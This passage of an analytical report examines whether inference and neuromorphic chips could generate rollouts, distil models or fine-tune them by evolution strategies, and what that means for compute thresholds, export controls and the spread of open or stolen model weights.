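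The share of training that could move to inference hardware depends heavily on whether it is measured in GPU time or in operations. Suppose a developer spends as many operations on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, rollouts take 85% of the reinforcement learning time, and weight updates run as many operations per second as pretraining. Moving the rollouts to inference hardware would remove 71% of all GPU time but only 12.5% of the operations.

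In this example, reinforcement learning as a whole runs at a fifth of the speed of pretraining. This is roughly in line with *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes that GPUs reach 15 to 35% of their peak in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. However, its appendix uses 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning.

### Rollouts on other chips

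Some developers already generate rollouts on different chips from the ones they train on. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, used chips from the Chinese companies Iluvatar and Huawei alongside Nvidia H800s for rollouts, and kept all the weight updates on H800s. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures:

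| | Iluvatar BI-V150 | Huawei A910X | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Peak operations per second per hourly dollar, trillions | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Bandwidth per hourly dollar, gigabytes per second | 3,636 | 2,888 | 1,675 |

For the same money, the Iluvatar chip provides slightly less arithmetic throughput than the H800 but more than twice the memory bandwidth, which rollouts mostly need. Neither chip is neuromorphic, but a chip that keeps its weights beside its computing circuits should also suit rollouts because it can read those weights quickly.

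NorthPole is fast enough to be useful for generating rollouts. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on batches of 8,192 rollouts. In one of He's runs, the average rollout reached 10,000 tokens after 320 updates. At that length, a batch would contain 82 million tokens. A NorthPole rack running Granite 8B generates about 30,000 tokens a second, so one rack would take 46 minutes and ten racks would take under five. But rollouts that long need a lot of memory for context, and NorthPole cards have little.

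Loihi 2 is much slower. A Hala Point has enough chips for 48 copies of Abreu and colleagues' 370-million-parameter model, excluding the model's first and last layers. At the measured speed, these copies would take over 11 hours to generate the same number of tokens. Keeping all the chips busy with different rollouts could shorten this to about half an hour at best.

### Reloading weights and matching precision

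The chips that generate rollouts need new weights after each update. *TensorHub* (2026) puts the interval between updates at a few minutes to tens of minutes, and the rollout GPUs must wait for the transfer to finish. A link of 20 gigabits a second connected Li and colleagues' clusters, and sending a trillion 8-bit weights over it would take nearly seven minutes.

That is slow, but pretraining couldn't use such a link at all. Each rack in Microsoft's trillion-parameter run produced 3.8 terabytes of gradients about every seven seconds, over 200 times as much data as the link could carry. Rollout machines can therefore be in a different building or city from the GPUs that train the model.

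Developers can also shorten the wait for new weights. One system in Gholipour and colleagues' survey speeds up transfers between clusters about 20-fold by using the fact that under 2% of the weights change at each step. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that fetches new weights while generation continues. In its tests, fetching took 6 to 30 seconds but delayed the rollouts by only 1.4 to 9.6 seconds.

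Another option is to keep generating answers with the old weights. He and colleagues consider this safe for accuracy when the weights are one update behind, but answers from much older versions can misdirect training.

A run of a few hundred weight updates wouldn't wear out an analog memory array. Even flash memory usually lasts for 100,000 rewrites, and the run would use well under 1% of those.

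Precision is harder to deal with. Many algorithms compare the probability that the model now gives each token with the probability it had when the model generated it:

ρ = p_now / p_then

If the weights haven't changed, ρ should be 1. But suppose a 4-bit rollout chip gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the 16-bit training program gives it 0.25. Then ρ is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and the algorithm acts as if the model had already become 25% more likely to choose that token. Gholipour and colleagues note that such differences arise even between two programs using identical weights, and a neuromorphic chip's lower precision would make them larger.

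Careful conversion reduces the differences, but it took up to two weeks for Granite and an hour and a half for SpikingBrain-7B's spike settings. Both are too long if the weights change every few minutes. The developer would instead have to round the weights quickly after each update and use the same rounded weights in the training program's forward pass.

Li and colleagues found nearly identical rewards across six scheduling methods over 30 updates. However, the six included a method they had excluded from their mixed-hardware tests, so the result is only weak evidence that mixing chips is harmless.

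### Generated data and distillation

The distillation behind SpikingBrain2.0 used the probabilities of the original model, or "teacher", but a "student" model can also learn from a teacher's text alone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how developers train smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of frontier models.

Generating training text with a teacher model suits inference hardware better than reinforcement learning does. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so the chip never has to reload them. The student trains only on the text, so small errors in the teacher's probabilities matter less.

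For D generated tokens, a teacher of N_T parameters and a student of N_S parameters, the number of operations is approximately:

C ≈ 2 · N_T · D + 6 · N_S · D

When a teacher model with 70 billion parameters generates the training text for a student with 7 billion, generation takes 77% of the total operations, compared with 25% when the two models are the same size. Inference chips could generate the text, but training the student on it takes 6 · N_S · D operations whatever its source, where N_S is the student's parameter count and D is the number of training tokens.

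Existing inference hardware could generate enough text to be useful for training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, one NorthPole rack could generate that much text in about five days. Generating 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train LLaMA-3, would take 63 racks about three months.

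But those speeds are for an 8-billion-parameter teacher, whose outputs would probably do little to improve a frontier model. Distillation is most useful for catching up with an existing model. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Generating data can also take a lot of computing outside the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for generated data, experiments and unreleased models, but the estimates don't separate these.

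### Training by forward passes alone

Evolution strategies train a model without a backward pass. They make small random changes to the weights, run the model with each changed version, and move the weights towards the changes that scored best. Unlike Forward-Forward and other local rules, they need only a score for the final output. The estimator is:

g = (1 / (σ · N)) · Σ_i f(w + σ · v_i) · v_i

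w ← w + α · g

Here w is the list of weights, v_i is the random change in trial i, σ is the size of the changes, N is the number of trials, f is the score, and α is the learning rate. On average, g points in the direction that raises a smoothed version of the score fastest.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is 2 · w_1 + w_2, both weights are 0.5, and the correct output is 2. The score is minus half the squared error. Real trials use random changes, but four evenly spaced ones with σ = 0.1 keep the arithmetic simple:

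| Change v | Weights tried | Output | Score f | f · v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | −0.02 | (−0.02, −0.02) |
| (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | −0.08 | (−0.08, 0.08) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.4 | −0.18 | (0.18, −0.18) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | −0.32 | (0.32, 0.32) |
| Total | | | | (0.40, 0.20) |

Dividing the total by σ · N = 0.4 gives g = (1, 0.5), exactly the gradient backpropagation would compute. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.55, and the output rises from 1.5 to 1.75.

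### Why larger models need more trials

Using only the trials (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would give (1.5, 1.5) instead. Those two trials show how the score changes when both weights move together, but not when they move in opposite directions. Each extra weight adds another direction to test.

For N random directions and d weights, the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly √(N / (N + d)). A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. With a million directions and a trillion weights, the cosine is about 0.001, so the update is almost entirely noise. Training can still make progress if the steps are small enough for the noise to average out, but it needs many more of them.

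This is only a tendency, because a model's score may depend strongly on just a few combinations of weights. That seems to be common in fine-tuning, where a few dozen trials can improve a model with over a billion parameters.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved that the average update approaches the true gradient as a model grows, provided that σ shrinks fast enough and some other conditions hold. The proof concerns the average over unlimited trials, so it doesn't remove the need for many trials.

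### A million trials on one GPU

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, makes each trial much cheaper. Normally, every trial needs its own altered copy of each weight matrix. EGGROLL builds the change E from two thin matrices A and B of rank r:

E = A · Bᵀ / √r

x · (W + σE)ᵀ = x · Wᵀ + (σ / √r) · (x · B) · Aᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 change needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All trials share the multiplication by the original matrix W, and only the small correction differs. As a result, EGGROLL can run at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference.

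The machines also send each other little data. Each can recreate the others' random changes from shared random seeds, so they exchange only the scores, and a million 32-bit scores take up 4 megabytes.

At rank 1, a trial's contribution to one weight is α · f · a_i · b_j, where a_i and b_j are entries of A and B. This is a three-factor rule, the form that Loihi 2's learning engine can apply. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* has since applied the approach to spiking networks.

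To test pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues built a 6-layer recurrent network of width 256 that calculates entirely in integers and stores each weight in 8 bits. They trained it on a single GPU to predict text one character at a time, using between 2 and 1,048,576 trials per update. The largest number gave the best loss, 3.40 bits per byte, and two trials did much worse. A Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation reached 3.58.

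The backpropagation baseline was easy to beat because it used plain gradient descent rather than an optimizer like Adam, and batches of only 16 sequences. A loss of 3.40 bits per byte is also poor. Saunders and colleagues' 2.44-billion-parameter spiking model reached about 1 bit per byte, assuming four bytes per token.

EGGROLL's largest setting took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, and the ratio of arithmetic operations was probably much higher. If the backpropagation baseline also processed 100 tokens per sequence before each update, EGGROLL used about 22,000 times as many operations. The GPU-hour ratio is much lower because backpropagation on such a small batch leaves a GPU mostly idle.

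A network of this size has roughly 5 million weights, about 1/200,000 as many as a trillion-parameter model. An H100 running for a month at its 8-bit peak performs about 5 × 10^21 operations, 1/20,000 of the 10^26 in a frontier-scale run. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. But even a run of 10^25 operations would take 2,000 H100s a month at peak speed, before counting any extra compute that evolution strategies need.

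On paper, Hala Point is three to six times as energy-efficient as a GB200 rack, which is far too little to offset a 180-fold increase in computing time. Evolution strategies could make pretraining on inference chips practical only if they needed far fewer trials.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning results are much better. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a GPU, while GRPO could generate only 64. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after 12 hours of training on 32 GPUs.

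The team also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. Rounding the weights had left the model unable to solve any of the school mathematics problems in the test, and training restored some of that ability. Because EGGROLL updates the rounded weights directly, it avoids the mismatch that arises when the training program uses more precise numbers than the chip that generates the rollouts.

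A later comparison, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested an earlier form of evolution strategies on two models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points, but the gap was larger for one model on Countdown, which scored 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. This contradicts the earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, which found evolution strategies clearly better on that puzzle. Abdi's team used Qiu's code.

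Evolution strategies also reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by about 10% while training it on Countdown. Accuracy kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off, whereas it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

Noise could explain the forgetting. Abdi and colleagues used 30 trials per update on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so most of each update was probably random, and the randomness builds up over hundreds of updates. More trials would reduce the noise, and Sarkar and colleagues used thousands in some fine-tuning runs. The result is therefore only a partial replication. It confirms that evolution strategies can fine-tune language models, but it doesn't show whether EGGROLL would cause the same forgetting.

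### Which routes could replace GPUs

Inference chips can generate rollouts and other data for training. This might remove most of the GPU time from a project dominated by reinforcement learning, but GPUs would still have to pretrain the model and perform every weight update.

Evolution strategies could let inference chips replace GPUs in fine-tuning, even if the chips can't change their own weights. NorthPole cards could run the trials, provided they could add EGGROLL's small corrections to each forward pass, and a host processor could calculate the new weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 8,192 trials, that calculation takes about 1.3 × 10^14 operations, or about two minutes at a trillion operations a second. A developer who started from an open-weight model might then need no GPUs, but someone would still have had to pretrain that model.

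## Consequences for controls on training runs

Inference chips can generate rollouts and might even fine-tune a model, but someone still has to pretrain it on GPUs or similar processors. That suggests a simple argument about neuromorphic chips and government controls:

1. Controls on training work because frontier-scale runs need many scarce, identifiable chips.
2. Neuromorphic hardware would undermine them only if it could pretrain competitive models without those chips.
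3. It cannot do so now.
4. So its progress does not yet threaten these controls.

"Controls" here includes both compute thresholds and measures that track or restrict the chips themselves, such as export controls. Compute thresholds are laws that give a developer extra duties once a training run passes a certain number of operations. The first premise fits the chip measures better, because a threshold can apply to a run on any machine, but a government looking for an undeclared run has to look for hardware.

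### Why laws count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using training compute as a legal trigger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Cloud companies can check compute from usage records without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost, so small developers mostly escape the rules. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

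They claim only that compute should be a first filter for picking out models to study more closely, and that tests of the model should then determine which safety measures it needs.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler largely accept this. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each only roughly. Each year, better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that small models often beat larger ones and that nobody has given a scientific reason for the chosen thresholds.

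In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues reply that a threshold needs to catch only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can designate a dangerous smaller model separately. This is a good defence of the threshold as a filter, but it means the threshold has to keep changing. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP.

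Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is now out of date. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to a model's compute. Erben and colleagues cite about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Cursor has since used more compute on post-training than its base model's pretraining took.

Heim and Koessler also warn that compute would become a worse guide if something replaced today's training methods. The methods that suit neuromorphic chips currently need more compute for the same result, so the threshold would catch some weak models but wouldn't miss the strong ones that regulators worry about. In the small experiments described earlier, spiking language models needed up to 15 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss, and training in four separate blocks needed about twice as much. If the factor of 15 held at scale,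 a spiking model trained with 10^26 operations would match a Transformer trained with about 7 × 10^24.

### What the three laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. This presumption puts the model in the class of models with "systemic risk".

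California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes computing power used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the new wording, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the state has adopted the amendment. The law takes effect in January 2027.

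| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Integer operations | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted |
| Later training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Kind of chip | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Route for updates | The Commission can amend the threshold | Yearly recommendations to the legislature from 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028, with any recommended changes |

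None of the three depends on the kind of chip, so a frontier-scale run on neuromorphic hardware would not be exempt just because it used no GPUs. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models refer to "GPUs or other hardware units" in explaining how to estimate compute.

The kind of arithmetic matters more, because the definition in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* covers only floating-point operations, whereas Loihi 2 and NorthPole mostly calculate with integers. Read literally, the EU's presumption would not apply to a model trained entirely in integers. The Commission's guidelines require developers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which covers 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point operations but does not clearly cover integer ones.

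This gap has little practical effect today. Developers have trained only small networks entirely in integers, such as the character-predicting model of about 5 million weights in the EGGROLL experiments. The Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Still, adding the word "integer", as California did, would easily close the gap.

Analog memory arrays raise a similar question under the American laws. They multiply by passing a current through a device, which is not obviously an integer or a floating-point operation. New York's original text was better on this point because it named those two types only as examples. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". A court might well count the equivalent digital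 operations anyway, but a legislature could write that rule into the law.

In another respect, the amendment made New York's law less dependent on hardware. The original definition also required a compute cost of more than $100 million, so cheaper chips could have taken a model out of scope without making it less capable. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run just above 10^26 operations would already have cost less than that. The new definition has no cost test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the law now identifies large developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead.

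Event-driven chips would also make it harder to count the operations used in training. Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and training data. For 23 models these differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. On a chip that skips silent units, the estimates could differ by that much even if the developer reported both accurately. If 5% of the units were active, the chip might perform a twentieth of the operations that the 6ND rule predicts. Before anyone trained a large model this way, regulators would have to decide whether skipped operations count.

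### Finding the machines

A threshold is useful only if regulators can tell when a developer has crossed it, and scarce, identifiable chips help them do so. Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers and report how many processors each one uses, for how long, and how the processors are connected. Chip sellers could disclose large sales. Governments could keep a map of big computing clusters and use satellite images and energy data to look for unlisted ones.

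These methods work best while few organizations own enough chips and the clusters are in few places, which Erben and colleagues think is true now. The methods have limits even for GPUs. For example, about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

Some of these checks work only for certain types of chip. A sales register that lists only GPUs would miss a neuromorphic machine, and so would a monitoring circuit built into GPUs, but a rule based on operations per second would include it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. About 5,000 Hala Points would reach that figure if the rule counted 8-bit integer operations.

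Energy use would still reveal a large neuromorphic cluster. Finishing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 Hala Points running at 20% of their peak, which would draw about 8 megawatts before cooling. An equivalent set of GB200s, also using 8-bit numbers, would draw about 25 megawatts. Eight megawatts is still a large industrial load, and someone would have to manufacture 3.7 million chips. Neuromorphic hardware capable of frontier training would therefore probably be scarce and identifiable too, at least at first. Even if the third premise failed, governments could extend their controls to the new chips if they noticed in time.

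### Conventional chips are the nearer substitute

The second premise concerns whether a developer could pretrain a competitive model without the controlled chips. Other conventional accelerators are much closer to making that possible than neuromorphic chips are. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself, so a register of only Nvidia GPUs would already miss one of the leading developers.

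Chinese GPUs matter more for export controls than neuromorphic chips do, because foreign governments can't restrict their sale inside China. The SpikingBrain team trained its larger model on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, using about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly 400 million times the compute used in the largest training run from random weights on a neuromorphic chip, which trained the spoken-command network on the SpiNNaker 2 prototype. In a speed test, the MetaX chips also reached a slightly higher share of their peak throughput than the GB200s in Microsoft's trillion-parameter run.

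The speeds and prices that Li, Nie and colleagues listed for their rollout experiments allow a rough comparison. The table shows what a run of 10^26 operations would take in 90 days if every chip reached 20% of its peak:

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Chips needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 989 (16-bit) | 65,000 | $280 million |
| Huawei A910X | 313 (16-bit) | 205,000 | $300 million |
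| Iluvatar BI-V150 | 96 (16-bit) | 670,000 | $320 million |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 17 (8-bit) | 3.7 million | — |

The Chinese chips would cost only 6 to 13% more than the H800s. Making enough of them and connecting them would be harder. A run on 670,000 chips has ten times as many processors to keep synchronized as one on 65,000, so it would probably run at less than 20% of peak. SpikingBrain used only hundreds of chips, so it doesn't show that Chinese hardware can support a frontier-scale run. But these are problems of quantity and engineering, since developers already know how to train large language models on such chips, using the same backpropagation on all of them.

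Loihi 2's row counts only arithmetic and ignores the chip's other obstacles to large-scale training.

A Chinese model trained on Huawei chips would weaken export controls, but the EU AI Act's threshold would still apply if the developer offered the model in the EU. A government worried about substitutes for export-controlled chips therefore has more reason to watch the output of conventional chip factories than the progress of neuromorphic research.

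### Could a chip designed for learning change the answer?

The third premise describes present machines, most of which were not designed to train large models, but a company could design one for that purpose. Analog arrays are the most plausible candidate, because the same devices can perform every step of training and are, in theory, fast enough for a frontier-scale run. A digital chip built around block-local learning is another possibility, and nothing in physics rules out either design.

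The usual reply is that such a machine would take a long time to develop, because the chip, its software and the training method depend on one another. Engineers can't choose the precision of the weights until they know how much the learning rule needs. Researchers can test the rule on GPUs, but only by simulating the chip, which can't show how devices wear out over months. A method that works with a million weights may also fail with a billion, as several local learning rules did. Each increase in size therefore needs a new round of tests on a bigger machine.

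The history of the field supports this reply. Intel unveiled the first Loihi in 2017, Loihi 2 in 2021 and Hala Point in 2024, and the networks trained on these chips still have fewer than a million weights. Researchers published EventProp in 2020 and ran it on SpiNNaker2 in a tiny network four years later. IBM's Tiki-Taka algorithms also date from 2020, and most tests of them still use simulated devices.

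Training runs on neuromorphic chips would have to grow about 4-trillion-fold to reach 10^26 operations. That would take 18 years if they grew fivefold a year, as training compute for leading language models has since 2020.

That figure is a poor forecast, though, because most researchers so far have worked on small devices with small budgets. A rich company could skip many of the intermediate sizes, as AI developers did when they moved from single GPUs to large clusters. AI tools could also speed up chip design and software development, but they would do less to shorten the months a factory needs to make each new version. The reply is a good reason to expect several years of delay, but not decades.

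Regulators would probably have some warning, because a developer would be unlikely to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a new kind of machine without trying smaller runs first. One early sign would be a language model pretrained from random weights on neuromorphic chips with about 10^20 operations, the scale that block-local and spiking models have reached on GPUs. That would be almost 4 million times the present record but only a millionth of a frontier-scale run. Large orders for chips with gigabytes of rewritable memory and fast links would be a more urgent sign. California's yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether outsiders can verify them, would be a good time to check for both signs.

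### If rollouts move to neuromorphic chips

Another objection to the argument's conclusion is that neuromorphic chips might weaken controls even if they are not used for pretraining, by generating the rollouts in reinforcement learning. GPUs would then do only part of the run's computation, and anyone who estimated the run's size from the GPUs alone would underestimate it.

The rollouts should still count legally. California and New York include the computing used for reinforcement learning on any hardware. The EU AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's guidelines go further and include the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer discards. If a model generates 100 answers and learns from the best 10, the forward passes for all 100 count.

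The effect on an outside estimate is smaller than it first appears. The Commission's hardware formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of processors, L is how long they run, H is the peak speed of each and U is the share of that peak they achieve. In the earlier example, a developer spends as many operations on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Moving the rollouts elsewhere removes 71% of the GPU time but only 12.5% of the operations.

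Suppose an outside observer knows the GPU time and assumes that U always has its pretraining value. The observer's estimate is three times too high if rollouts run on the GPUs, but only 12.5% too low if they run on other chips. The second error is well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers in their own figures. Moving rollouts to other chips would also leave the GPUs used for pretraining just as visible.

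That result depends on the model learning from most of what it generates. The share of computing spent on generation can be much higher, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained through games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so generation took over 99% of the computing. A language model trained this way could do most of its computing on inference chips, and an estimate based on GPUs would miss nearly all of that computing. Erben and colleagues would count the search toward the training total, because each move depended on the model's state at the time.

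Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about synthetic text that any model could learn from. They would exclude the computing used to generate it, partly so that developers who generate text are treated the same as those who buy it. In the earlier example, where a 70-billion-parameter teacher writes text for a 7-billion-parameter student, generation takes 77% of the operations. If the text stayed private, the Commission would count all the operations, while Erben and colleagues would count only the 23% spent on training the student. For a developer who relies heavily on generated data, the choice of rule changes the official total more than fourfold, whichever chips are used.

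## Consequences for controls on deployment and the spread of trained models

Training thresholds apply to whoever trains a model. Once the model exists, anyone with its weights can run it on a suitable machine, and neuromorphic chips are much better at running models than at training them. This suggests a second argument, with a less reassuring conclusion than the one about training:

1. Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them.
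2. The cost and location of inference limit who can use the copies, and how widely.
3. Neuromorphic hardware lowers that cost.
4. So it weakens controls that rely on inference being expensive or centralized.

The claim about cost is the weak point. It is plausible for models small enough to run on a phone, but nobody has shown that it holds for the largest models.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

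The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long a new ability stays under its developer's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

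The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. An average varies less, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

The lag is longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and found that the gap was no shorter. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2, the top open-weight model in AISI's tests, to be well behind the strongest closed American models.

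All these estimates leave out models that companies use privately, so the distance from the true frontier is longer.

### Published weights and stolen weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI adds that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But the public knows the model is out, and defenders have had some months to prepare using better closed models.

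A thief could take the newest model without any lag, and nobody else might know. Anyone can rent a cloud server to run a published model, but running a stolen one there risks discovery, so the thief would depend more on private hardware.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that expensive inference makes weights less worth stealing, because the thief still has to pay to run them. Suppose a model costs $100 million to develop and the thief would need to spend $900 million on inference. Stealing the weights saves 10% of the total. If better chips cut the inference bill to $300 million, the theft saves 25%. Cheaper inference therefore makes both stolen and published weights more valuable.

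Ord makes an exception for someone who needs the model for only a few tasks, such as getting help with a chemical weapon. The price of inference already barely limits that person. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A chip that cut these bills by two thirds would make a big difference only to someone with a very large number of targets.

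### Which controls depend on inference hardware

Work on governing inference has only recently caught up with work on governing training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of controls built into chips, found that most were designed for training. Its follow-up, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), lists 20 controls that could apply when a model runs. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, including token counts, account checks, rate limits, output filters and off-switches.

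These ratings assume that a large commercial provider runs the model. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a well-resourced state that runs its own, and treats local use as a gap in coverage. The controls therefore differ in how much a cheap private machine would weaken them:

| Control | Effect of cheap private inference |
|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Weaker, because users of open-weight models need no cloud account |
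| Provider monitoring, rate limits and bans | Unchanged for closed models, absent for local copies |
| Chip export rules | Weaker if the rules don't cover the new chips |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Weaker if inference moves to many small sites |
| Decisions to release weights | Still effective, but each release has larger consequences |
| Security of unreleased weights | Still effective, but theft becomes more rewarding |
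| Legal duties on developers | Unchanged |

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can use it only subject to its provider's checks, however cheap private chips become. Neuromorphic hardware weakens controls on use only after a model's weights are released or stolen.

Export rules already have trouble with inference. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that American controls concentrated on training hardware and overlooked chips that are good at running models, such as Nvidia's H20. Policy has since moved toward both looser and tighter controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how new licensing in January 2026 reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, while Congress took an interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud.

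A rule that measures only arithmetic speed could miss neuromorphic chips, because generating text depends more on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) gives a NorthPole card's memory bandwidth as 13 terabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a GB200 GPU. But the card has only 192 megabytes of that memory, so a sensible rule would measure memory capacity as well as bandwidth.

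Cheaper inference also weakens training thresholds slightly, because a model can make up for less training by using more compute on each answer. Ord cites an estimate that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. On that basis, tripling inference compute would have the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1.7 to 3, well short of the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and California's. The gains from more inference also level off eventually.

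Developers' duties don't depend on hardware. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so these powers are most useful before a release.

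In the United States, that decision is still largely the developer's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open weights but decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

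### Whether neuromorphic chips make inference cheaper

Most claims for neuromorphic hardware concern energy, which is a small part of the cost of inference in a data centre. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Li and colleagues put the total cost of the similar H800 at $2.00 an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled the electricity bill, a chip that used no energy would save only 7%. To save much more, it would also have to be cheaper to buy for the same output. Kashif and colleagues describe small production runs and high engineering costs, which suggests that neuromorphic chips are more expensive for now.

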